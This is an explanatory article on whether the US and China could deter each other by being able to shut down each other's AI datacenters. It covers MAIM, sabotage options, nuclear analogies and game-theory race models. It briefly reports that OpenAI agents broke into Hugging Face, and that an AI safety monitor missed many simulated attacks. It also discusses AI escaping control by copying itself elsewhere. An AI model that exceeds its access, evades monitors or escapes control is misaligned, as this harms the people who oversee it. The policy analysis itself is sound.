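# Mutual shutdown capabilities over rival states' AI datacenters

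## What would it mean for rival states to be able to shut down each other's AI datacenters?

Two states have a mutual shutdown capability when each can disable the other's frontier compute, the largest clusters of AI chips, which can train or run the most capable AI models. Writers on AI and national security discuss it mainly as a way for the United States and China to restrain each other's AI development. A state can threaten to disable its rival's compute through cyber operations, sabotage or force, or the rival can agree to a shutdown switch that both states control.

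Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Amazon have a datacenter at New Carlisle, Indiana. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Suppose that each country is training its most advanced model at its site, that Beijing can shut down New Carlisle and Washington can shut down Horinger, and that both governments know this. (Nothing public shows that either has this ability today.) A training run, the computation that produces a model, lasts weeks or months. If Washington learned partway through that the model at Horinger was likely to give China a lasting military advantage, it could end the run or delay it while diplomats talked. Beijing could do the same to New Carlisle, so each government would have to plan its own program knowing that the other could interrupt it.

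A state might want to be able to shut down a rival's AI datacenters because it fears that the rival will gain a decisive advantage from AI or lose control of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company, argues that AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could give one state a "strategic monopoly" and put even its rivals' nuclear deterrents in doubt. The paper also warns of an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even a tenfold overall speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. The paper argues that, with present safeguards, people who started such a process at full speed would probably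 lose control of it, and the harm would spread beyond their own country.

A state that fears a rival's lead in AI has reason to shut down the rival's datacenters and keep running its own. If the fear is that humans will lose control of an AI system, both states have reason to shut down datacenters at home as well as abroad, before the system can copy itself somewhere else.

### What a shutdown would act on

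Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI buildout, counts a group of buildings as one AI datacenter if they are close together (usually less than 10 kilometers apart), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that developers use hundreds of thousands of chips to train a frontier model. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, is a little over two meters tall, and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary datacenter, based on figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

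The racks stand close together because the chips have to exchange results quickly. Cables and switches link the chips, and management computers coordinate the work. A fault in this network can stop the chips from working as one machine without damaging any of them.

So much power in so small a space produces more heat than fans can remove. Operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips; the liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. If cooling fails, the chips overheat and perform worse. Electricity comes from the grid, on-site power plants, or both, with diesel generators in reserve. The plans for one of Anthropic's datacenters list 238 emergency generators. Anyone who wanted to shut down a site by cutting its power would therefore have to disable several sources.

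A rival could also sabotage a datacenter through the people who work there. Hendrycks and colleagues list recruiting or extorting insiders among the possible methods. About 3,000 workers were on site at OpenAI's Stargate datacenter in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. Projects of this size draw their builders from several organizations, and Epoch AI considers it hard to vet them all. A site also depends on its staff to recover from sabotage, since they find the fault, repair it and restart the run.

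A defender would struggle to hide a datacenter because its cooling equipment has to sit in the open, where satellites can see it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) infers that one building had begun operating by May 2026 from the moving fans on its cooling towers and the cars parked in front. A rival could use the same signs to check whether a halt had taken effect, though the images do not show who is using the chips or for what purpose.

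### How large the sites are

New Carlisle is the largest operating AI datacenter in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as updated in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at about 946 MW, then Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW, close to the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Epoch expects about 80 percent of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

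The ranking also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest planned datacenter that Epoch tracks, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Horinger has about 170 MW of power, and Epoch AI projects 351 MW for early 2028. The gap between the two countries' sites is larger in computing capacity than in power. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its computing capacity. It runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and its capacity equals that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick.

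A state that loses its largest site still has the others. Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a total facility capacity of about 20.4 gigawatts, most of them in the United States. Allowing for normal cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle accounts for about 6 percent of that total. Stopping it would interrupt whatever Anthropic was training there but leave most American frontier compute running. The opening example is too simple because a state would have to reach many sites to shut down a rival's frontier compute, and the United States has more of them.

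A site can also run many jobs for many customers, so a switch that cut off the whole site might take down chatbots and business software along with the model in training. A switch that stopped only final training runs would be too narrow, because developers could continue the rest of their research. Ostrovsky points out that experiments and abandoned models use many times as much compute as the final run.

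### Three effects, and two sources of the ability

A reversible halt stops the computation but leaves the chips, the buildings and the partly trained model intact. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a run can resume from the latest copy once power, cooling or permission is restored. The victim mainly loses time, and how much depends on how long the rival can keep the site down.

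An attack that degrades output lets the training run continue but leaves developers with a worse model than they expected. Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers quietly spoiling the training process, and compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that covertly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Because the method depends on nobody recognizing it, it makes a poor warning, and a developer who blames an ordinary bug may train the model again.

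Destroying a datacenter's hardware or buildings could cause a long delay. According to Epoch AI, a site like Abilene takes around two years to build, although xAI reportedly built its earlier Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days. Replacing Horinger at its present size would cost about $6.4 billion, if Huawei could get the chips. But even a missile strike would not affect copies of the model that the developer keeps elsewhere. A state that feared a rival's lead might consider a two-year delay a good result, but one that feared an AI system already out of control would need to know where else that system was running.

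Any of these effects can follow from threatened vulnerability, which is exposure to a shutdown that the rival can impose without consent. Negotiated vulnerability is exposure that a state has accepted by agreement. Its simplest form is a joint off-switch, an agreed mechanism by which more than one state can halt specified compute. Chinese hackers who had reached New Carlisle's cooling system could shut it down, and so could a Chinese official using a right that Washington had granted. The machines would be equally idle either way, but hackers keep their access secret, and they lose it once the defender finds and closes it. Both governments know about an agreed switch, which lasts until one of them repudiates the agreement or finds a way around it.

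Some arrangements combine agreement between states with the threat of attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings that states will not fortify their datacenters. A state that signed one would agree to leave its datacenters vulnerable, but would not be consenting to the attacks themselves.

### From the rival AI deployment problem to *Superintelligence Strategy*

By 2022, writers on AI governance were calling the underlying dilemma the "rival AI deployment problem." A state faces this problem when it has convincing evidence, with a probability above 75 percent, that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and it fears what that deployment will do to its interests or values. The state has three possible responses.

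A state can let its rival go ahead with developing AI. This avoids a conflict but leaves the rival to decide alone how cautious to be and what the AI is for. Great powers rarely accept this, but the United States did when it alone had the atomic bomb and did not attack the Soviet Union.

A state can seek an agreement with its rival that nobody will deploy an AI system until its developers can prove it safe and that the states will settle which uses are acceptable. The difficulty is giving each side grounds to believe that the other is keeping its word. One idea for doing this came from permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Two states could each give the other the power to prevent certain computations from starting or to stop them in progress, which would be a joint off-switch, though the idea doesn't go by that name.

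A state can also coerce its rival with sanctions, clandestine operations or the threat of military strikes. Iran's nuclear program faced all three. Sabotage probably delays a determined state without stopping it, and each more forceful step risks an escalation that neither side intended. On this analysis, an agreement was the least bad response, and careful threats were useful mainly for bringing states back to negotiation.

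Hendrycks and colleagues considered much the same dilemma in 2025 but based their strategy on coercion. They rule out acquiescence because they think superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. They expect a voluntary pause to collapse because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check on the other. They call the resulting standoff, in which states sabotage and so deter a rival's bid for AI dominance, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also claim that this deterrence already exists, which is a separate question from whether it would be desirable.

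They return to cooperation as a way to keep the standoff stable. They name four tools, which differ in whether a state uses them to gather information or to disable a project, and in whether it acts alone.

| | One state acting alone | States acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about an AI project | Espionage | Verification |
| Disabling an AI project | Sabotage | Joint off-switches |

The capabilities in each row depend on those in the other. A state that can disable datacenters but cannot see into them may hit one that only serves consumers. If it can see a dangerous project but cannot stop it, it can only protest. The paper covers the four capabilities unevenly. Its chapter on deterrence covers sabotage at length, from tampering insiders to strikes on power plants, and it discusses inspections. The chapter mentions joint off-switches only once, in the list of tools, and does not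 explain who would hold them or how they would work.

### Emergency switches at home, and what states have agreed

AI companies are building emergency shutdowns of their own. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now reads the reasoning of other agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, but when it ran the same 40 simulated attacks ten times, the system missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

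A developer uses these procedures when its own system misbehaves. They give foreign governments no control, and they would not stop a developer whose model is working as intended and pulling ahead of everyone else's. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closer to giving outsiders a way to shut down AI systems. Under the proposal, chips would need a valid operating license to run.

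The US government's power over datacenters on its own soil is weak. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully stop a runaway AI system by cutting its electricity. If that is right, Washington would have to create a fast, lawful way to stop private datacenters before it could promise Beijing a share in that power as part of a negotiated arrangement.

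As of early December 2026, no state had publicly adopted a mutual shutdown arrangement. In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official wording from both capitals, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), covers risks, benefits and incidents but gives neither side a way to stop the other's compute. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

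When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen later that month, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that Bessent disclosed this in a television interview and that no written statement from the talks contains it. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire had already said that September's modest results were perhaps close to the most the relationship could bear, because China trails in AI but remains close enough to believe it can catch up.

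## How can being vulnerable to a rival make both states safer?

A state normally protects whatever a rival might attack. In the Cold War, though, the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept that each could destroy the other's cities. Neither could expect to gain from a nuclear war that would destroy its own cities, so both had a strong reason not to start one. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction (MAD).

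Supporters of mutual shutdown capabilities hope vulnerable datacenters could have a similar effect. A government has less reason to attempt a breakout (a bid for a decisive lead in AI) if it expects its rival to stop the attempt. It also has less need to race if it knows it can stop its rival.

### The nuclear precedent

MAD depends on a secure second strike, meaning that enough of a state's weapons must survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return. Without that assurance, both states have a reason to strike first in a crisis. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even between two rational governments. Washington might think a Soviet attack unlikely, but know that Moscow feared an American one and might attack out of fear. That would give Washington more reason to strike first,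 and Moscow would know this too. A government whose weapons would survive an attack can wait to see whether an alarm is false, and its rival can count on it to wait.

Schelling argued in *The strategy of conflict* (1960) that this concern can reverse the usual advice about disarmament. Suppose that a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate, and that each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of its missiles. If the state starts with 200, the attacker needs about 200 missiles to bring it down to 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs about 800, and if it starts with 800, about 2,400. A treaty that allowed each side 200 missiles would therefore leave each with just enough for a disarming first strike, while under a limit of 800 neither side would have nearly enough.

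A second strike deters by punishment. It punishes the attacker for destroying the victim's cities, though it cannot save them. Deterrence by denial works by making an attack fail, so the attacker has nothing to gain. The political scientist Robert Jervis linked denial to strategists such as Albert Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn, who wanted nuclear forces that could fight a war as well as punish an attacker. Jervis put more weight on retaliation. He argued that a state that arms for its own safety ordinarily makes its neighbors less safe, a problem he and others called the security dilemma. Secure retaliatory forces offered a way around it because both superpowers could have them at once.

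Missile defenses threatened this arrangement. Suppose Soviet defenses could stop 100 missiles. They would be of little use against a full American attack, but if Moscow struck first and destroyed most of the American missiles, its defenses might stop the rest. Defenses could therefore make a first strike more tempting, and the United States would have had to build more missiles to be sure of retaliating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended areas with 100 interceptor missiles in each, too few to protect the whole country. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) writes that the idea of stability through mutual vulnerability, which people came to associate with Schelling, arguably provided the treaty's intellectual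 foundation.

Schelling compared the nuclear standoff to an exchange of hostages. A ruler who sent his children to live at a rival's court gave the rival a way to punish him, and so a reason to believe his promise of peace. Undefended cities serve the same purpose. Schelling accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that a weapon able to kill civilians but not to hit the other side's missiles is safer for both states than one that can hit them, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first.

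A datacenter that a rival can shut down serves as a milder kind of hostage, since nobody has to threaten a population. A state that leaves its frontier compute exposed to shutdown gives its rival some assurance that it will not use the compute for a breakout. As when a ruler gave his children as hostages, the pledge works only if the state values what it has exposed.

A state can also exploit its rival's vulnerability. Gavin points out that Schelling recommended mutual vulnerability as a source of stability while also advising the US government on how to exploit the fear of nuclear war. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling proposed using nuclear weapons to signal resolve. Gavin takes this to mean being prepared to launch a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, objected that the Soviets might answer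 three weapons with six, the Americans would then use twelve, and sooner or later someone would decide to strike with everything. A state that could shut down its rival's datacenters would face a similar temptation. It might threaten a shutdown to win a dispute over trade or territory unrelated to AI, and the rival would then have good reason to end its vulnerability.

### How a shutdown differs from nuclear retaliation

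A datacenter shutdown has to come before a rival's breakout succeeds, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the attack it is supposed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends MAIM, the strategy of deterring a breakout by threatening sabotage. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. MAIM deters mainly by denial, because the rival expects its attempt to fail, though losing expensive hardware would also punish the rival.

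A secure second strike matters less for datacenters than for nuclear weapons, because shutting down a rival's compute does not destroy its means of retaliating. If the United States disabled Huawei's datacenter at Horinger, China could still disable New Carlisle, because its hackers, agents and missiles are somewhere else. But unlike a nuclear arsenal, the ability to shut down datacenters can stop working once a rival's breakout has succeeded, since copies of the winning model may be out of reach and the winner may be strong enough to block any response.

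Attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, also matters less. A government must know who attacked it before it can retaliate, but a sabotaged training run stops even if nobody identifies the saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which is right for stopping a project. But they also want states to signal alarm through increasingly severe interventions, and a government cannot heed a warning without knowing who sent it.

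The two cases also differ in what a state should protect. Reinforced silos made both superpowers safer because the missiles inside could still be used to retaliate after an attack. Hardening a datacenter is more like building missile defense, because a state could break out more easily if no rival could reach its datacenter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became resistant to every kind of sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

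Some researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The nuclear precedent can be used to argue for either vulnerability or resilience, because cities were exposed while missiles were protected. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is that states will attack each other's AI industries out of fear, but a rival's resilience is a problem if the main danger is a breakout.

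### When restraint pays

A simple calculation can show how likely a shutdown has to be before it deters a breakout. (The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any of the authors discussed here.) Let W be the value to a state of a successful breakout, S the value of restraint, and L the value of what it has left after a rival shuts its project down. Let q be the probability that the rival acts in time. A state that attempts a breakout gets W with probability 1 − q and L with probability q, so the attempt is worth

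(1 − q)W + qL.

Restraint is worth S. It pays better than the attempt when S is greater than that sum, which, if W is greater than L, rearranges to

q > (W − S)/(W − L).

If W is 100, S is 40 and a shutdown leaves the state with nothing (L = 0), restraint is the better choice when q exceeds 0.60. That threshold rises to about 0.86 if a shutdown leaves the state with 30. If it leaves the state with 40, q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

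*Refining MAIM*, by the AI safety organization MIRI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. One is that the threat must outweigh what the deterred state stands to gain, which the inequality expresses in numbers. Several others affect q, the chance of a timely shutdown, which falls if the rival can't see that the state has crossed a red line, lacks the means to respond, or is unwilling to use them.

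The inequality also shows how a state can make its rival easier to deter by leaving its own datacenters exposed. If Beijing cannot stop an American breakout, restraint may leave it at Washington's mercy, so its S might be only 20. With L at 0, Washington would then need a better than 80 percent chance of stopping China in time to deter Beijing. If Beijing can shut down American frontier compute, restraint is less dangerous, so its S might rise to 60 and Washington would need only a better than 40 percent chance.

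The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a state in a race tries to slow its rival while speeding up its own work, whereas mutual deterrence slows both states.

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raise an objection that corresponds to the case where L equals S. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival sabotage it, because it loses the program either way. If so, the state may as well attempt the breakout, since it might succeed, and if it failed it would be no worse off than if it had held back. With L and S both at 40, even a 90 percent chance of a shutdown would not deter it, because the attempt would be worth 46 and restraint 40.

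The objection is stronger the more a state has to give up to show restraint. If it has to give up all advanced AI, S may be close to L. But if it only has to forgo fully automated AI research (an intelligence recursion), it can keep its commercial models and much of its other research. A strike that destroyed its largest datacenters would take those away too, so S would be well above L. A brief, reversible shutdown would leave them mostly intact, which makes it less dangerous to use but also a weaker deterrent.

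Even when the threat of a shutdown fails to deter a breakout, the shutdown itself can still prevent it. In the example with a 90 percent chance of a shutdown, the state makes the attempt, but the rival stops it nine times out of ten. However, the rival then has to carry out its threat, perhaps repeatedly, and risks war each time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the RAND researchers that threats can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. They want governments to attach the severest threats to the most dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, so that a racing state has a reason to choose safer ones. The state would also have to spend money and time protecting its datacenters, which would leave less for research. If it continued despite warnings and refused to negotiate, other governments would learn its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state facing such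 a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

The invented numbers can illustrate this reply's point about safer methods. If L and S stay at 40, no threat can make restraint the better choice. Suppose that successful recursion is worth 100, and that slower research under human supervision would bring a smaller lead worth 70. Without a threat, the state chooses recursion. If its rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping recursion but only a 20 percent chance of stopping supervised research, recursion is worth 52 and supervised research is worth 64, so the state chooses supervised research. It still races, but more slowly and with humans in charge of the work.

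This works only if the rival can tell the two methods apart from outside and refrains from attacking the safer one. If the rival were equally likely to stop either method, the state would go back to recursion.

### Does a greater danger slow the race?

The scale of destruction possible in a nuclear war is itself a reason for caution. David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that an AI race lacks this restraint.

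Tan first considers a nuclear first strike. Let I be the cost of launching it, D the cost of the disaster if the enemy retaliates, and π the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. A state that waits keeps the peace, which Tan values at roughly zero. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.9, victory must be worth more than about 122 to justify an attack. Doubling D raises the threshold to about 233. If D stays at 1,000 but the enemy protects its forces better and π falls to 0.5, the threshold is 1,020. Greater destruction and a more secure second strike both make an attack less attractive.

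In Tan's AI race, I is the investment needed to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and D is the loss to each state if it is not. Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy instead, with the same chance of disaster. Each state therefore faces an expected loss of (1 − π)D whether it deploys or waits, so this loss does not affect its choice. If the winner takes everything, deploying is better than waiting whenever the prize is worth more than I/π, which is about 11 with the same numbers.

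Suppose that the prize is worth 50. Deploying has an expected value of −65, since the state gains 45 on average but spends 10 on the investment and expects to lose 100 from disaster. Waiting while the rival deploys has an expected value of −100. The state would not deploy if it could be sure that its rival wouldn't, but if it believes that its rival is about to deploy, it will deploy first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region." Here it runs from 11 to 122, and doubling the loss from disaster extends it to 233.

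The incentive to deploy is even stronger if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state gives its own AGI a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. Even if the prize were worth nothing, the state would expect to lose 110 by deploying and 200 by waiting, so it would still prefer to deploy.

Monitoring solves only part of the problem in this model. A state that sees its rival is years from success has time to be careful. But if it sees that its rival is about to succeed, it may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits. In this example, the loser's share would have to be about 48 percent to remove the incentive to deploy earlier than would be best for the two states together.

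*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint that has not undergone peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that developers can build it safely.

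In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, while a state that wins after pausing causes none. The paper's formulas show how bad the catastrophe has to be, relative to the value of a safe victory, before pausing serves a state's own interest. For two evenly matched states that are fairly certain what superintelligence requires, with nothing for the loser, the answer depends on the rival:

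- If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- If the rival races, a state should pause only when catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad.

The thresholds are far apart because a pause achieves much more when the rival joins it. Pausing alongside a rival that has also paused cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 12 percent to zero, while pausing alone cuts it only from 15 percent to about 12 and gives up most of the state's chance of winning. Between the two thresholds, each state pauses if it trusts the other to do the same and races if it does not. Below 1.6 both race and above 8.9 both pause, whether or not they trust each other. A smaller advantage for the winner makes states more willing to pause. If the loser of a safe race still receives 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the thresholds drop to about 0.8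 and 5.9.

An unequal race can go differently. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. By the same formulas, the leader should pause even if its rival races, because its lead leaves room for delay and it wants to avoid disaster. The rival should race, because that is its best chance of overtaking the leader. This is a problem for any plan that relies on an American pause to persuade China to stop.

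In these formulas, one state still wins even when both pause, and it wins safely. The formulas therefore compare reckless development with careful development rather than with a ban. This probably makes pausing look more attractive than a moratorium under which neither state could expect to win.

The two models differ most in what they assume will happen if one state holds back.

| | Tan's AI race | Roussel and colleagues |
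|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The race is under way and the rival will deploy | Both states choose whether to race or pause |
| Effect of one state's restraint on the risk | None | A small reduction if the rival races, and a large one if it also pauses |
| What the loser of a safe race gets | Almost nothing, unless the states agree to share | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner |
| Effect of a worse catastrophe | None on the decision to deploy first | A stronger reason to pause |

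A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon also allows for stable cooperation. As Tan summarizes it, both states can find restraint worthwhile when the expected harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing, since the states in the RAND model decide before the race begins. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. Such verification matters most between the two thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model, where each state will pause only if it believes the other is pausing.

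Neither Tan nor Roussel and colleagues give a state the option of stopping its rival's project. The following calculation adds that option to Tan's race and is not Tan's own. Suppose each state has a probability q of shutting down the other's project after the other has invested in it but before it can deploy. A racing state then invests I either way but has only a 1 − q chance of reaching deployment, so the prize must be worth more than I/((1 − q)π). With the earlier numbers, a 50 percent chance of a shutdown raises the threshold from 11 to 22, and a 90 percent chance raises it to 111, close to the 122 of the nuclear example. The size of the catastrophe still cancels out, so the restraint comes entirely from the likelihood of investing for nothing. An unreliable shutdown capability would add little restraint, and the calculation leaves out the chance that using the capability would start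 a war.

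## Do the leading AI powers already deter each other by the threat of sabotage?

A threat to shut down a rival's AI project deters the rival only if the rival believes it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers already have good reason to believe such threats. They present MAIM both as a description of states' current situation and as a policy states should adopt, and critics have mostly disputed the description.

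### The argument for MAIM

The argument starts from the fear that a rival will either use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no superpower would wait to find out which, and each would try to disable the other's project first. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises would not remove this fear. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

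Hendrycks and colleagues also think that sabotaging a large AI project is much easier than protecting one. They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, which runs from spying to open war:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders tamper with the model, its training data or the factories that make the chips, or hackers quietly make the model worse.
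3. Overt cyberattacks: hackers visibly disrupt a datacenter's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks: the state strikes the datacenters themselves, which the paper considers probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities: the state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down. As MIRI points out, it also lets the attacker find out whether milder methods are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of such attacks can restrain states without a long treaty negotiation, as long as they recognize the position they are in.

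The claim that this deterrence already exists combines four others:

- Each state can disable the other's project.
- Each would want to if the project looked dangerous enough.
- Each knows that the other is willing.
- This knowledge has changed what they do.

The first two can be true of states that do not deter each other. In the late 1940s, the United States had atomic bombs, long-range bombers and a motive to stop the Soviet atomic program, but the Soviet Union continued it and tested a bomb in 1949.

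Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper leaves it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter on their article who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer. In the commenter's view, the factual part is that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects, and have an incentive to do so if a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. That covers the first two claims, but not whether either government expects the other to act or has changed its plans as a result.

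### Can each state disable the other's project?

Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the AI race.

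These are good reasons to think that a state could interrupt a rival's project. In MIRI's analysis of MAIM, David Abecassis doubts that it could do much more. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice sabotage and go back to an earlier copy. Malware that breaks machines may reach only a fraction of them. Abecassis says even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. AI chips differ in design and belong to different operators, who could cut the power before an attack spread to every chip. Missiles would have to hit many sites, and everyone would know an attack had taken place.

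Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play out an imagined crisis. In two of these, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides have often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing both but stopping neither. Abecassis had not come across a game in which hacking or missile strikes halted AI development, even when they were unrestricted. He admits that this is a small sample, and a game's result also depends on what its players and organizers already believe about sabotage.

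Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is not confident that sabotage would delay a rival by even a few months, and wonders how much that delay would matter. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. Hacking would also become harder once companies accepted the burdens of a serious defense.

Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the leading American projects would have let Chinese developers catch up, provided their own work continued. Theft could have a similar effect, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. The commenter who defended MAIM counts theft as an attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But the United States has more computing power, so it could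 pull ahead again, and China would have to keep stealing or sabotaging to stay level.

Sabotage may make a project less useful without stopping it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so. If American officials could not rule this out, they might hesitate to trust the model with military work. But they would also know that China could easily make a false claim, so they might doubt it.

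Sabotage could therefore plausibly slow a particular AI project, but the claim that it could stop a country's AI development is much weaker. Both countries may be vulnerable, though not equally, because most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. This may make Chinese frontier compute easier for Washington to disable than American compute is for Beijing.

Defenders of MAIM can accept much of this. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's article agreed that doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter thought these doubts were not yet a serious problem, since security is poor and frontier datacenters are few, but expected states to have to deal with them eventually.

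### Would either state want to?

How much a state would risk to stop its rival depends on what it thinks would happen if it lost the race. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else could respond, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

James Fearon, a political scientist, disputes this in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear attack. That would require a first strike that reliably destroyed the enemy's arsenal or a near-perfect defense against whatever survived, and no state could test either under real conditions. The enemy could also use decoys, act unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other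 ways to deliver its weapons. Even if AI gave a state a far larger economy and much stronger conventional forces, it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

To show how hard the task would be, Delaney gives the example of a state sending tiny drones to set off small explosions that temporarily block the enemy's missile launchers. The drones would be unlikely to block every launcher, and dozens of warheads might still be ready to launch.

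If Fearon is right, China could lose the AI race and still deter an American invasion, so it would have less reason to risk a nuclear war by attacking American datacenters. It would still have some reason to attack, because a richer and better-armed United States could put pressure on it in other ways, and nuclear weapons offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody controls. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

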